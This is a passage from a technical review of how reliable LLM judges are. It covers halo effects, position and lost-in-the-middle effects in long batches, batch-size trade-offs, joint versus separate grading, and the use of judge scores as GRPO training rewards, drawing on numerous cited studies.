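| Qwen3-32B | 11.3% | 28.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.7% | 28.9% | 39.1% |

Little of this is due to chance, since repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. The larger Qwen models were more consistent on yes-or-no verdicts but not on scores.

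Qwen3-32B gave exactly the same set of HealthBench verdicts both ways for only 36% of the conversations. This is roughly what we would expect if verdicts changed independently, since ten verdicts that each have an 88.7% chance of staying the same would all do so 0.887<sup>10</sup> = 30% of the time. These figures are not evidence of a halo effect, because they don't measure whether the verdicts on one answer became more alike. Reordering the criteria can also flip a verdict.

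Zhang and colleagues tested whether grading all the criteria in one call makes verdicts less accurate. They used two judges, the small Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, and took the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct. Joint grading lowered both accuracy and agreement between repeated calls, each in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B also became more lenient, accepting more criteria at every position in the list, especially early and in the middle, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. A halo effect should make a judge more lenient on answers that give a good impression and harsher on those that give a poor one, so general leniency is a different problem.

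The verdicts also served as rewards for training two small models. Answers to the same question more often received identical rewards under joint grading, which leaves less for a model to learn from. Separate grading produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. Most of the differences were tiny, but all five that exceeded 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 favoured separate grading.

Results from newer commercial models are less worrying, though also less specific. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric (the list of criteria) in view. The paper mainly tested whether cheap classifiers could replace LLM judges, and it reached the same conclusions in both modes. However, it did not test for a halo effect, and individual verdicts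 could still have changed between modes.

Some developers already guard against halo effects by grading each criterion in a separate call, as in *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework. This multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that the cost rises by far less.

An even more direct test would change one trait of an answer and see whether the grade for another trait moves. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes a halo test of this kind, in which the prompt praises or criticises one attribute and the model rates another. The paper covers 30 biases, and each appeared in at least some of the 20 models tested. But the scenarios were management decisions. To test grading, a researcher could rewrite answer D in clumsy prose without changing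 any facts, then check whether its accuracy grade falls.

### Does a strong answer lift the next candidate?

If a halo effect carried over from one answer to the next, putting the excellent answer A first would raise the grade of the middling answer C. The experiments with search passages, which come closest to testing this, mostly found the opposite.

"Halo" is a misleading name for what studies of batch grading measure. The answers in a batch are separate texts, usually by different models, so a good impression of one is not an impression of another. The name also implies that a strong answer raises later grades, when it may lower them. "Anchoring" describes the first case, "contrast" describes the second, and "context dependence" covers cases where the direction is unknown.

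The term "halo effect" would fit better if the prompt showed that several answers had the same author. Suppose a prompt contains one student's answers to five exam questions, and an excellent first answer leads the judge to treat the student as able and overlook a mistake in the fourth. The impression is then of the student, and each answer is one thing the judge rates about them. The same could happen if a batch labels each answer with the name of the model that wrote it and one model appears more than once.

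## Does a judge overlook answers in the middle of a long batch?

LLM judges can become much worse at telling good items from bad ones in very long batches, though not always in the middle. When three judges scored 90 search passages in one prompt, they lost most of this ability towards the end, and GPT-4o showed a dip in the middle. The judges were far steadier with batches of 30. No published experiment seems to have tested whether judges neglect the middle of a long batch of rival answers.

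### The original finding

The effect is named after *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which studied question answering rather than grading. The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained one question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage held the answer, and the others covered related topics. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions and counted how often the model's reply contained a correct answer.

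The table shows accuracy with 20 passages. The last column shows how often the model was right with no passages at all.

| Model | Slot 1 | Slot 5 | Slot 10 | Slot 15 | Slot 20 | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |
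| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the passage containing the answer moved from the first slot to the tenth, where the model was less accurate than with no passages. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct lost less than five points in the middle. LongChat-13B was most accurate when the passage was at the start and improved only slightly at the end.

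These prompts were short by current standards, at about 3,000 tokens for 20 passages. Even with ten passages and about 1,500 tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76.8% when the passage containing the answer came first to 61.2% when it came fifth.

Liu and colleagues also tested models on a simpler task, finding a random code in a list and copying the value next to it. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every position, while a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in a list of 300 entries. Giving the code before the list as well as after it raised that model's accuracy to 100%. Putting the question both before and after a set of Wikipedia passages hardly changed the results, so a model that can find a string anywhere in a prompt may still make poor use of a passage.

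### Why the middle might suffer

Researchers have proposed causes in the model's architecture, in the way it encodes position and in its training.

The architectural explanation starts with attention, the step in every layer where each token takes in a weighted average of other tokens. Most LLMs have a one-way mask, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the effect of this design before training, when the weights in each average are equal.

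Take a prompt of three tokens and a model with two layers. After the first layer, token 1 still contains only itself, token 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, and token 3 is an equal mix of all three. In the second layer, token 3 averages these results. Token 1's share of it is now (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%. Token 2's share is 28%, and token 3's own share is 11%. The first token has the most influence because it has fed into every later one. For a long prompt and *H* layers, the influence of a token at relative position *x* (near 0 at the start, 1 at the end) is

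influence = (ln(1/*x*))<sup>*H*−1</sup> / (*H* − 1)!,

which rises steeply towards the start.

Real models also have residual connections, which carry a token's existing content past each layer and add the new content to it. If each token keeps half of its old content and takes the other half from the average, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, and the middle token now has the least influence.

Chowdhury measured the same U-shape in an untrained 24-layer model, with or without position encodings, and it was still visible after training. However, the measurements show how strongly each token affects the final one, not how often the model answers correctly. Before training, only the very last token has the advantage at the end, so the theory alone doesn't explain why a model makes good use of the whole last passage. Chowdhury suggests that training spreads this advantage to earlier tokens,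 and presents the U-shape as a starting point that training can work against rather than a fixed limit.

Position encodings could add to the problem. Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits the vectors that attention compares into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The match between two tokens therefore depends on how far apart they are. Some pairs turn faster than others, and once a fast pair has made a full turn, it no longer gives a consistent signal about distance. Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* that in a typical set-up about 53 of 64 pairs still give a consistent signal at a distance of 100 tokens, but only about 30 do at 32,000.

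This could explain why models use distant text less well when the question comes at the end of the prompt, but not why they often use text at the start better than text in the middle, even though the start is further from the question.

The same researchers changed the position numbers so that relevant sentences counted as closer to the question, without moving any text. On NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the evidence share few words, this raised the average accuracy of four small open models by 9 to 18 percentage points. On an easier question-answering task, it added less than three points. Distance may therefore matter most when the evidence is hard to recognise. But the method also blurs the word order of irrelevant sentences, so some of the gain may come from making those sentences less distracting.

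A third explanation is training data. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to repeat the whole list tended to begin with its first items. Models that had to repeat only the last one to seven items became better at recalling the end. When the researchers trained GPT-2 models on both tasks together, accuracy was U-shaped, with the lowest recall in the middle of the list. A larger Llama model recalled nearly everything, though it too started from both ends of the list.

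The preference for the start depended on architecture as well as training. It appeared in another kind of model that processes text from left to right, but not in T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions. It disappeared when the researchers disrupted "attention sinks", the first few tokens of a prompt, which attract a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning.

More varied training can reduce the effect. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers depended on short segments of about 128 tokens, placed in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The trained model lost far less information from the middle. So the architecture may create the effect, while training determines how much of it remains.

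### Do current models still lose the middle?

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary with the model, the task and the length of the prompt. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer one reason why earlier studies disagreed. They placed a short relevant text at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and tested open models with context windows (the most text a model can handle at once) of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the prompt filled up to half of the window, accuracy was lowest for text in the middle. In fuller prompts, the start gradually lost its advantage over the middle, and accuracy was highest near the end. *HELMET* (2024) similarly reports that models given up to 128,000 tokens often used text in the middle better than text at the start.

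Simple lookups can work well anywhere in a long prompt. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no loss of accuracy in the middle of prompts that filled up to 97.5% of Claude's context window. But each question named a drug, a target and a test, which together identified a single fact. A judge looking for flaws in an answer rarely has such specific details to search for.

Esmi, Nezhad-Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to batch grading in *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance*. They gave four models up to 20,000 Twitter posts in one prompt and asked them to list, by number, the posts that suggested depression. They conclude that newer models have largely overcome the lost-in-the-middle effect, because the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did not cluster in the middle. But most of the posts that Grok-4 found were near the start.

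However, an even spread of errors can also mean that a model neglects the whole list. Half of the posts were labelled "depressed", and with all 20,000 in the prompt, accuracy was only 50–53%, which is about chance. Around 95% of the posts that GPT-5 listed as depressed were correct, so it must have found no more than about 6% of the depressed posts. The study is also weak evidence about the effect of position, because the researchers judged the pattern by eye from a single run, and the prompt they print for this task is a copy of the one for sorting maths problems.

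### Ninety passages in one prompt

The best evidence on position in long grading batches comes from Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*. Three LLM judges scored passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, with 1, 30 or 90 passages in each prompt. To test the effect of position, the researchers shuffled each set of 90 passages 15 times and averaged the scores of relevant and irrelevant passages separately at each position. With 90 passages in a prompt, the gap between the two averages almost vanished towards the end, and GPT-4o also showed a dip in the middle. With 30, the judges separated relevant from irrelevant passages fairly well throughout.

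A shrinking gap between the scores for relevant and irrelevant passages is a different problem from lower scores overall. In the invented table below, two judges each score equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant passages. One becomes stricter towards the end of the batch, while the other stops telling the two kinds apart.

| Slot | Stricter judge: relevant, irrelevant | Judge losing discrimination: relevant, irrelevant | Average score, both judges |
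|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6, 1.0 | 2.6, 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 45 | 2.2, 0.6 | 1.8, 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 1.8, 0.2 | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 |

The average score falls by the same amount for both judges, so a developer who checked only the average at each slot could not tell them apart. Adding 0.8 points to every score in slot 90 would correct the stricter judge's scores but not the other judge's, which contain almost no information about relevance.

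In the real experiment, the loss made the rankings much worse. The next table gives their nDCG@10 scores (higher is better). Each cell shows the results for passages scored individually, in shuffled batches of 30, and in shuffled batches of 90, with one score per passage.

| Judge | Legal search | Web search (DL-19) | Covid research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.449, 0.438, 0.290 | 0.698, 0.707, 0.554 | 0.789, 0.798, 0.633 |
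| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.418, 0.349, 0.264 | 0.664, 0.632, 0.525 | 0.778, 0.726, 0.613 |
| Nova Pro | 0.417, 0.447, 0.327 | 0.677, 0.687, 0.513 | 0.800, 0.782, 0.590 |

Scoring passages in batches of 30 instead of individually made little difference to GPT-4o's and Nova Pro's rankings but made Claude 3 Sonnet's worse. Increasing the batch size from 30 to 90 lowered every judge's ranking score by between 0.085 and 0.192. On the legal collection, the search engine's original ranking scored 0.372, so all three judges made it worse when they scored 90 passages at a time.

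Most of this damage appeared when the passages were shuffled. When they stayed in the search engine's order, GPT-4o scored 0.435 on the legal collection even with 90 passages in a prompt. The engine had put many relevant passages near the front, where the judges performed best. Competing answers usually aren't sorted this way, so a good one is as likely to be in slot 80 as in slot 1.

The weak scores at the end may reflect miscounting rather than neglect of the later passages. The judges had to return 90 scores without passage numbers, so if a judge skipped passage 40, every later score would belong to the wrong passage. In a shuffled batch, the gap between relevant and irrelevant passages would then vanish from that point on. Miscounting explains a dip in the middle less well, because a judge that had lost count would have to make an opposite mistake to recover. All three models are also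 old by now.

### Prompt length, slot and number of judgments

A batch of 90 answers has a longer prompt than a batch of 30, its later slots are further from the start, and the judge has to write three times as many scores. Any of these differences could cause errors, and few experiments separate their effects.

Pipal and colleagues separated prompt length from the number of judgments. In another test, they gave the same eight models 25 tweets per prompt and asked them to code each tweet on 4, 10 or 25 variables. Going from 4 to 25 variables raised the number of labels per reply from 100 to 625 and lengthened the instructions from about 2,300 tokens to 5,700. Compared with coding one variable at a time, coding 25 at once reduced accuracy by 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points for seven of the models and by 15.5 for GPT-5-nano.

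The researchers then wrote a control prompt that also had 5,700 tokens of instructions but asked for only four variables, with background text on content moderation filling the remaining space. All eight models did about as well with this prompt as with the short one, so the extra judgments caused the loss, not the extra length. But the control added only about 3,400 tokens, and the models could ignore all of them. It doesn't show that adding 3,400 tokens of answers to grade, or 100,000 tokens of any kind, would be harmless.

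The number of items a model has to check can also matter when the length in tokens stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested whether models could find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of random words. GPT-5.4 succeeded 92% of the time when 128,000 tokens held 26,000 words, but only 10% of the time when they held 60,000 shorter words.

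Near-misses had an even larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6 found the sequence in 97% of the original lists, but in only 1% after the researchers scattered eight decoy sequences, each with one pair out of order, through the text. When they placed the same decoys close to the correct sequence, the model succeeded 98% of the time. Many failures occurred because the models ran out of room for their reasoning, so they do not show that the models could not read the text. But the task resembles a hard batch of answers, in which many look right and differ from the best one in a single detail.

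Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, tested how many items a judge can handle in one batch. Four models screened the titles and abstracts of 790 records for a medical review of stem cell treatment after a heart attack, in batches of 1 to 790. Of these records, 93 were relevant. The researchers ran each batch size ten times and measured sensitivity, the share of relevant records that a model included.

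GPT-5 mini's sensitivity was 0.99 at 100 records per prompt, 0.88 at 200 and 0.48 at 400, where the model missed about 48 of the 93 relevant records. The researchers put its effective limit at about 150 records, but that limit does not apply to the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had a sensitivity of 0.98 with all 790 records in one prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.98 at 200. GPT-5 stayed at 0.97 or above in batches of 10 to 200 but produced no valid table at 400.

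The share of irrelevant records that GPT-5 mini correctly excluded also fell, from at least 0.96 in smaller batches to 0.92 in batches of 400, although the last figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.81 to 1.00). A judge that had simply become stricter would have excluded more of these records, so this looks more like the loss of discrimination in Korikov and colleagues' long batches. Miscounting is a less likely cause here, because the model had to number every record and give a reason for each decision.

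The experiment doesn't show which slots were most affected, because all the runs used one fixed order of records. Larger batches also increased the prompt length and the number of decisions together, but Pipal and colleagues' results offer some evidence that the number of decisions mattered more. In their tests, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano also lost 27 to 36 points of accuracy in batches of 250 or more and often returned unusable replies, while the Google and Alibaba models lost only 3 to 4 points by 1,000. Tweets are much shorter than abstracts, yet GPT-5-mini began failing at a roughly similar number of items in both studies. The two studies used different reasoning settings, however, which limits the comparison.

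### Small batches and long documents

A batch of four short answers contains perhaps a thousand tokens and requires four grades. The recent results give little reason to expect a current judge to overlook the second or third answer. If an answer's grade changes with its place in the batch, position bias or the influence of neighbouring answers is a more likely cause. But the 2023 results with ten short passages show that a short prompt doesn't guarantee equal use of every position, at least in an old model.

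Batches of long reports or agent transcripts are riskier. An agent transcript, or trajectory, records every step an AI system took on a task and can fill tens of thousands of tokens. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that judges of trajectories were fairly accurate below 4,000 tokens and much less so above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most for LLM judges that compared two trajectories in one prompt, and more gradually for models trained to score one trajectory at a time. The paper suggests that putting two trajectories in a prompt doubles the load, but the two groups also differed in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a prompt.

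The judges often failed to penalise a safety violation in the last step if the earlier steps had gone well. A judge that overlooked only the middle should have caught an error at the end, so this looks more like a halo effect from the earlier steps.

Judges are less accurate on long transcripts even when they assess them step by step. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy on individual steps was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower for the longest quarter of trajectories, and accuracy in finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Part of the second drop is expected because a longer trajectory has more wrong steps to choose from. Judges tended to miss small factual errors in long messages, but a Gemini model that reasoned before answering stayed fairly stable. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which studies judges of long computer tasks, distinguishes failing to select the relevant evidence from failing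 to see what it implies. Making better use of the middle of a transcript would mainly reduce the first kind of error.

Order can also strongly affect comparisons of long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same slot in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one data set, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing. This does not show that length was the cause, because the pairs may also have been close in quality. In shorter pairwise tests, length hardly predicted consistency.

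A direct test would put the Moon essay with the two-week cycle (answer D) in a batch of forty and move it between slots while the other essays stay in the same order. It would then repeat this with a corrected copy of D and compare the grades slot by slot. If the judge detects the mistake, the two copies should get different grades, and the gap should shrink in slots where the judge overlooks the text. Asking for all forty grades in one condition and only D's in another would show whether errors come from overlooking the text or from having to write many judgments. Moving the mistake from the start of the essay to its middle would show whether a judge can also overlook the middle of a single long answer, a problem that grading the answer alone would not prevent.

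## When does judging answers together help?

Judging answers together can improve a ranking, because comparing answers can reveal what one of them lacks or gets wrong. The gain is large for difficult translations and for maths, but close to zero for search passages. On one adversarial test, the ranking gets worse. Some of the gains that researchers credit to judging answers together come from averaging many scores.

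### What a rival answer adds

When answer A is in the same prompt, a judge can notice that Moon answer C leaves out the Sun, which A mentions. If another answer says the cycle takes four weeks, the judge has a reason to check D's claim that it takes two.

Judging answers together can also help to separate those that would get the same grade alone. Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each question from 1 to 10, each in its own prompt, and 20.4% of questions ended in a tie.

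*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested joint grading on translations. Judges scored up to four translations of one sentence, either in separate prompts or in a joint prompt where they compared and ranked the translations before scoring them. The researchers measured the share of translation pairs that each judge ordered correctly. Five test sets used human ratings. A sixth, harder set contained idioms, slang and specialised terms, and paired an expert's translation with a machine's.

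| Judge | Five ordinary sets, average | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, separately | 57.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, together | 66.4% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, separately | 52.6% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, together | 64.9% | 81.8% |
| Small model that writes a score, separately | 50.6% | 38.4% |
| Small model that outputs a number directly, separately | 62.8% | 58.8% |
| Small model, together | 62.5% | 73.9% |

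Ties explain part of the gap. On the hard set, the expert's translation always counts as better, so every tie is an error. But even if all of Gemini's errors in separate grading were ties, breaking them by coin toss would raise its accuracy only to 51.3 + 48.7/2 = 75.6%, well below 88.9%. At least 13 points of the gain must therefore come from something else, most likely from comparing the translations directly.

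The three small models all started from Qwen2.5-7B. On the ordinary sets, the model that outputs a number directly scored each translation separately and did as well as the joint judge, which saw all the translations together. Its scores can take any value, so they rarely tie. For these translations, coarse written scores seem to have been a bigger problem than having no other translations to compare. But on the hard set, the joint judge did 15 points better than the model that outputs a number directly.

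### A scale built from unrelated items

Grading items together can help even when they answer different questions. *BatchEval* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 grade ten unrelated items per prompt on one criterion, such as coherence, then repeated this for five rounds with different batches and averaged each item's scores.

They compared three procedures. In the one-stage version, the judge analyses and scores each item in turn. In the two-stage version, it analyses all ten items before scoring any, so it can use every analysis when it scores each item. The three-stage version adds a ranking step between the analyses and the scores.

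They also tried three ways of forming new batches after each round. The first was random. The second grouped items with similar scores from the previous round, in the hope that the judge would make finer distinctions. The third sorted the items by score, cut the list into ten bands and put one item from each band in every batch, so that each batch ranged from poor to good.

The table shows how closely the scores on a set of chatbot replies followed human ratings. The standard version of BatchEval works in two stages, uses batches of mixed quality, and gives decimal scores. Each row below it changes one of these three features.

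| Method | Pearson correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| One item per prompt, 20 scores averaged | 0.682 |
| The same, with scored examples | 0.700 |
| BatchEval, standard version | 0.752 |
| One stage | 0.728 |
| Three stages | 0.734 |
| Random batches | 0.731 |
| Batches of similar quality | 0.671 |
| Whole-number scores | 0.739 |

Across four benchmarks, BatchEval's correlation was on average 10.5% higher than the best earlier method's, at 64% of the cost. The gain was much smaller with a weaker judge. On 125 dialogues, the correlation rose from 0.703 to 0.750 for GPT-4 but only from 0.696 to 0.706 for GPT-3.5.

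The ranking step lowered the correlation because the judge relied on it too heavily. When Yuan and colleagues deleted the rankings and scores from the three-stage replies and asked for new scores based on the analyses, the correlation returned to 0.751.

Grading items of similar quality together worked less well than grading them one at a time. The overall level of the scores drifted further from the items' averages over all the rounds, as if the judge had adjusted its scale to each batch. This matters for rival answers, because good models often give answers of similar quality. A judge may still rank four excellent answers correctly, but their scores may not be comparable with those from another batch.

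### How much comes from averaging?

Yuan and colleagues explain part of their gain with an identity about averages. If a judge scores an item several times, then

squared error of the average = average squared error of the scores − variance of the scores.

Suppose people give an item a 3. Two calls that both return 4 have an average squared error of 1 and no variance, so their average is still wrong by 1. Two batches that return 2 and 4 have the same average squared error, but their variance is 1 and their average is 3. Before averaging, BatchEval's scores were both more accurate and more varied than those from individual prompts. This variation comes from the same dependence on context that makes a single batched score unreliable, so it helps only when scores from several batches are averaged.

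Korikov and colleagues tested averaging on the 90 search passages per query described earlier. They compared rankings by nDCG@10, a 0-to-1 score for how well a ranking fills its top ten places. On legal search, averaging 15 scores per passage instead of using one raised GPT-4o's nDCG@10 from 0.449 to 0.468 when it judged passages individually, and from 0.438 to 0.513 when it judged them in shuffled batches of 30.

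The table shows results with 15 scores per passage, first from individual prompts and then from shuffled batches.

| Judge | Legal search | Web search (DL-19) | Covid research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.468, 0.513 | 0.736, 0.763 | 0.801, 0.861 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.435, 0.413 | 0.686, 0.719 | 0.798, 0.821 |
| Nova Pro | 0.429, 0.498 | 0.693, 0.721 | 0.833, 0.843 |

Batch grading did better in eight of the nine cases and needed far fewer calls. Fifteen rounds with three batches each take 45 calls, half as many as grading the 90 passages individually just once.

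Most of the advantage depended on shuffling. When GPT-4o scored the same legal batches 15 times in the same order, it reached 0.471, about the same as averaged individual grading, perhaps because position bias cancelled the benefit of seeing other passages. Shuffling the passages within each batch raised this to 0.506, and mixing passages between batches raised it to 0.513.

Shuffled batches may also do better because averaging their scores separates passages that would otherwise tie. A model grading a passage on its own may return a 2 nearly every time, which leaves many passages tied, whereas different batches produce a mixture of 1s, 2s and 3s. Results from Frohmann and colleagues suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. They calculated Qwen3-4B's scores from its probabilities for each grade, which avoided random sampling and made ties unlikely. Averaged over 18 collections of search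 passages, the untrained model reached about 0.432 when it scored passages individually, 0.370 with one set of batches and 0.465 with the average of ten shuffles. The average over shuffles therefore contained information that the individual scores lacked.

Averaging several scores for each answer can also separate close answers. Lail and Markham had each answer graded in a separate prompt. With eight scores per answer, the tie rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, and GPT-5.4 picked the best answer on 81.5% of questions instead of 71.7%.

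### Where shared context helps and where it hurts

Frohmann and colleagues ran the same trained version of Qwen3-4B with one item per prompt and with several, to measure how scoring items together affects a single model. They had trained it on batches so that its scores would vary less when the order changed. The shared prompts contained 10 passages for a question that needs two of them to answer, 20 passages for a search query, or up to four answers to one question. The table shows how the ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when items shared a prompt.

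| Material | Change, one order | Change, average of ten orders |
|---|---|---|
| Maths answers (PPE-MATH) | +0.096 | +0.132 |
| Knowledge questions (PPE MMLU-Pro) | +0.074 | +0.076 |
| Passages for two-step questions | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| General answers (RewardBench-2) | +0.020 | +0.036 |
| General answers (Nectar) | +0.006 | +0.026 |
| Search passages | 0.000 | +0.020 |
| Adversarial answers (RM-Bench) | −0.040 | −0.033 |

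The results were similar for a model trained to score answers individually. It scored 0.719 on the maths answers, compared with 0.805 for the batch-trained model with a shared prompt, but it did better on RM-Bench, at 0.754 against 0.721. The differences therefore do not arise only because the batch-trained model was unused to scoring single answers.

To check whether the gain on two-step questions came from the content of the other nine passages, the researchers replaced them with unrelated text of the same length. The score was 0.048 higher with the real passages than with this filler. The extra length and changed position accounted for only 0.003, and the longer answer template lowered the score by 0.008. This makes sense for two-step questions, because a passage about a film's director becomes relevant once another passage names the director.

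Judging maths answers together may help for a similar reason. If three of four solutions reach the same result, the disagreement is a reason to recheck the fourth. But nobody has tested whether the judge checks the reasoning or just follows the majority. Following the majority would fail whenever most answers share a mistake. The loss on RM-Bench shows that the other answers can mislead a judge, and comparing answers can amplify some of the judge's existing biases.

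Labels made in batches can also help train a judge that later grades passages one at a time. Frohmann and colleagues had Qwen3-4B label search passages either individually or in batches, then trained new scorers on each set of labels and had them grade passages individually. Scorers trained on batched labels did better than those trained on individual labels, by 0.029 if both had trained on single passages and by 0.010 if both had trained on groups of 20, even though the individual labels ranked known relevant passages higher. Rescaling the individual labels to match the distribution of the batched ones did not close the gap, so the cause remains unclear.

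Yang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their successful individual scorer was trained on preferences Gemini gave while seeing all the translations together, and the weak one on grades Gemini gave to each translation separately, though the two scorers also produce scores differently. Training on batched labels does not always give an individual scorer the benefit of judging answers together. On the maths answers, Frohmann and colleagues' individual scorer reached 0.723 with batched labels and 0.719 with individual ones, far below the 0.805 of the model that saw several answers at once.

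### A reference example in place of rivals

If other candidates help a judge mainly by giving it a scale, one scored example might serve instead. In Lail and Markham's test, described earlier, showing the judge a scored answer to a different question raised accuracy by one to two percentage points with a single call and by almost nothing with eight calls.

An example from a different category of question worked as well as a good one from the same category, with 72.4% accuracy for both. This suggests that the example gave the judge general information about the scale rather than showing what a good answer to that kind of question looks like. A single sentence telling the judge what to focus on, such as whether the mathematical steps are correct, helped more, adding 3.0 points with one call and 2.1 with eight.

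These gains are small compared with the best results from joint grading, perhaps because an answer to another question cannot show what this one lacks, as a reference answer to the same question can. For their final comparison of translation systems, Yang and colleagues returned to grading each translation separately, with a human translation in the prompt. They describe using a reference as similar to grading a group of two. Every candidate is then compared with the same reference, but someone has to supply a good one for every question.

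### Lower cost at similar average accuracy

The most dependable benefit of batching is lower cost. In an example from Pipal and colleagues with 100,000 texts and four variables, batching cuts the cost of using a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50. Most of the models they tested lost little accuracy in batches of up to 100.

Batching saves a larger share of the input when items are short relative to the instructions. If the instructions take *I* tokens and each item takes *t*, a batch of *b* items uses *I*/*b* + *t* input tokens per item instead of *I* + *t*. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and tweets of 50 tokens, a batch of 25 reduces the input per tweet from 1,050 tokens to 90, a saving of 91%. With answers of 1,000 tokens, the same batch size reduces the input per answer from 2,000 tokens to 1,040, and no batch size can save more than half. Batching can also save time. Frohmann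 and colleagues' trained model took 45% less time per query with 20 passages in a prompt than with one.

When Pipal and colleagues had models sort tweets into six topics, some models became more accurate as batches grew. The researchers suggest that seeing other tweets helped the models distinguish the topics. But on the simpler task of deciding whether a tweet was relevant, most models lost five to nine points when prompts reached 1,000 tweets.

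Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, argue more strongly for batches. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort titles of US congressional bills by policy topic, with 1, 10, 100, 500 or 1,000 titles in a prompt. In more than half of the prompt designs, at least one of the larger batch sizes was more accurate than one title per prompt. This is weak evidence that batches improve accuracy, because if batch size made no difference, each of the five sizes would be the most accurate about a fifth of the time, and one of the four larger sizes would be the most accurate in about 80% of designs.

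Both studies report averages, which can stay level while many individual verdicts change, as Xie and Alanwar found.

### Group scores as a training reward

Training is where comparison has its strongest theoretical case. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same question and a judge gives each a reward *r*. The training signal for answer *i* is

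*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Yang and colleagues found that individual grading often gave top marks to translations of clearly different quality, which removes the signal. Grading the answers together can restore the signal. If a batch makes the judge one point harsher on every answer, the formula cancels the shift by subtracting the mean.

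A translation model trained with joint scores gained 7.5 points on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, averaged over seven language pairs. The baseline had no reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of joint scoring from the benefit of further training.

Joint ranking may also make rewards more repeatable. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) compared two ways of assigning rewards to eight answers for each of 500 prompts, running each method four times. One method scored each answer alone, and the other ranked together the answers that had passed a correctness check. The average variance of the rewards was 0.026 with individual scores and 0.016 with joint ranking. But a lower variance can also mean that the rewards cover a narrower range. And if the answers kept the same order in every run, a judge that always favoured the first slot would look perfectly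 stable. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) also argues that relative judgments are steadier than separate scores, and builds its rewards from tournaments between answers to the same query.

The GRPO formula can also magnify small errors. Suppose four answers are equally good, but the judge gives the last one 4.9 and the others 5. The signals are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last, the same as if the last had scored 1. A slight position bias among near-equal answers can therefore have the same effect on training as a real difference in quality. Randomizing the order of the answers turns this bias into noise but doesn't remove the error.

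*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports how position bias changed in a new judge that compares pairs of texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first text about 60% of the time, while the new judge initially favoured the second. During reinforcement learning, the new judge's share of verdicts for the first text moved towards 50%, but it varied from one training batch to the next. Weighting the training signal to counter position bias reduced that variation. A judge that chooses each position equally often can still reverse many of its verdicts when the texts swap places.

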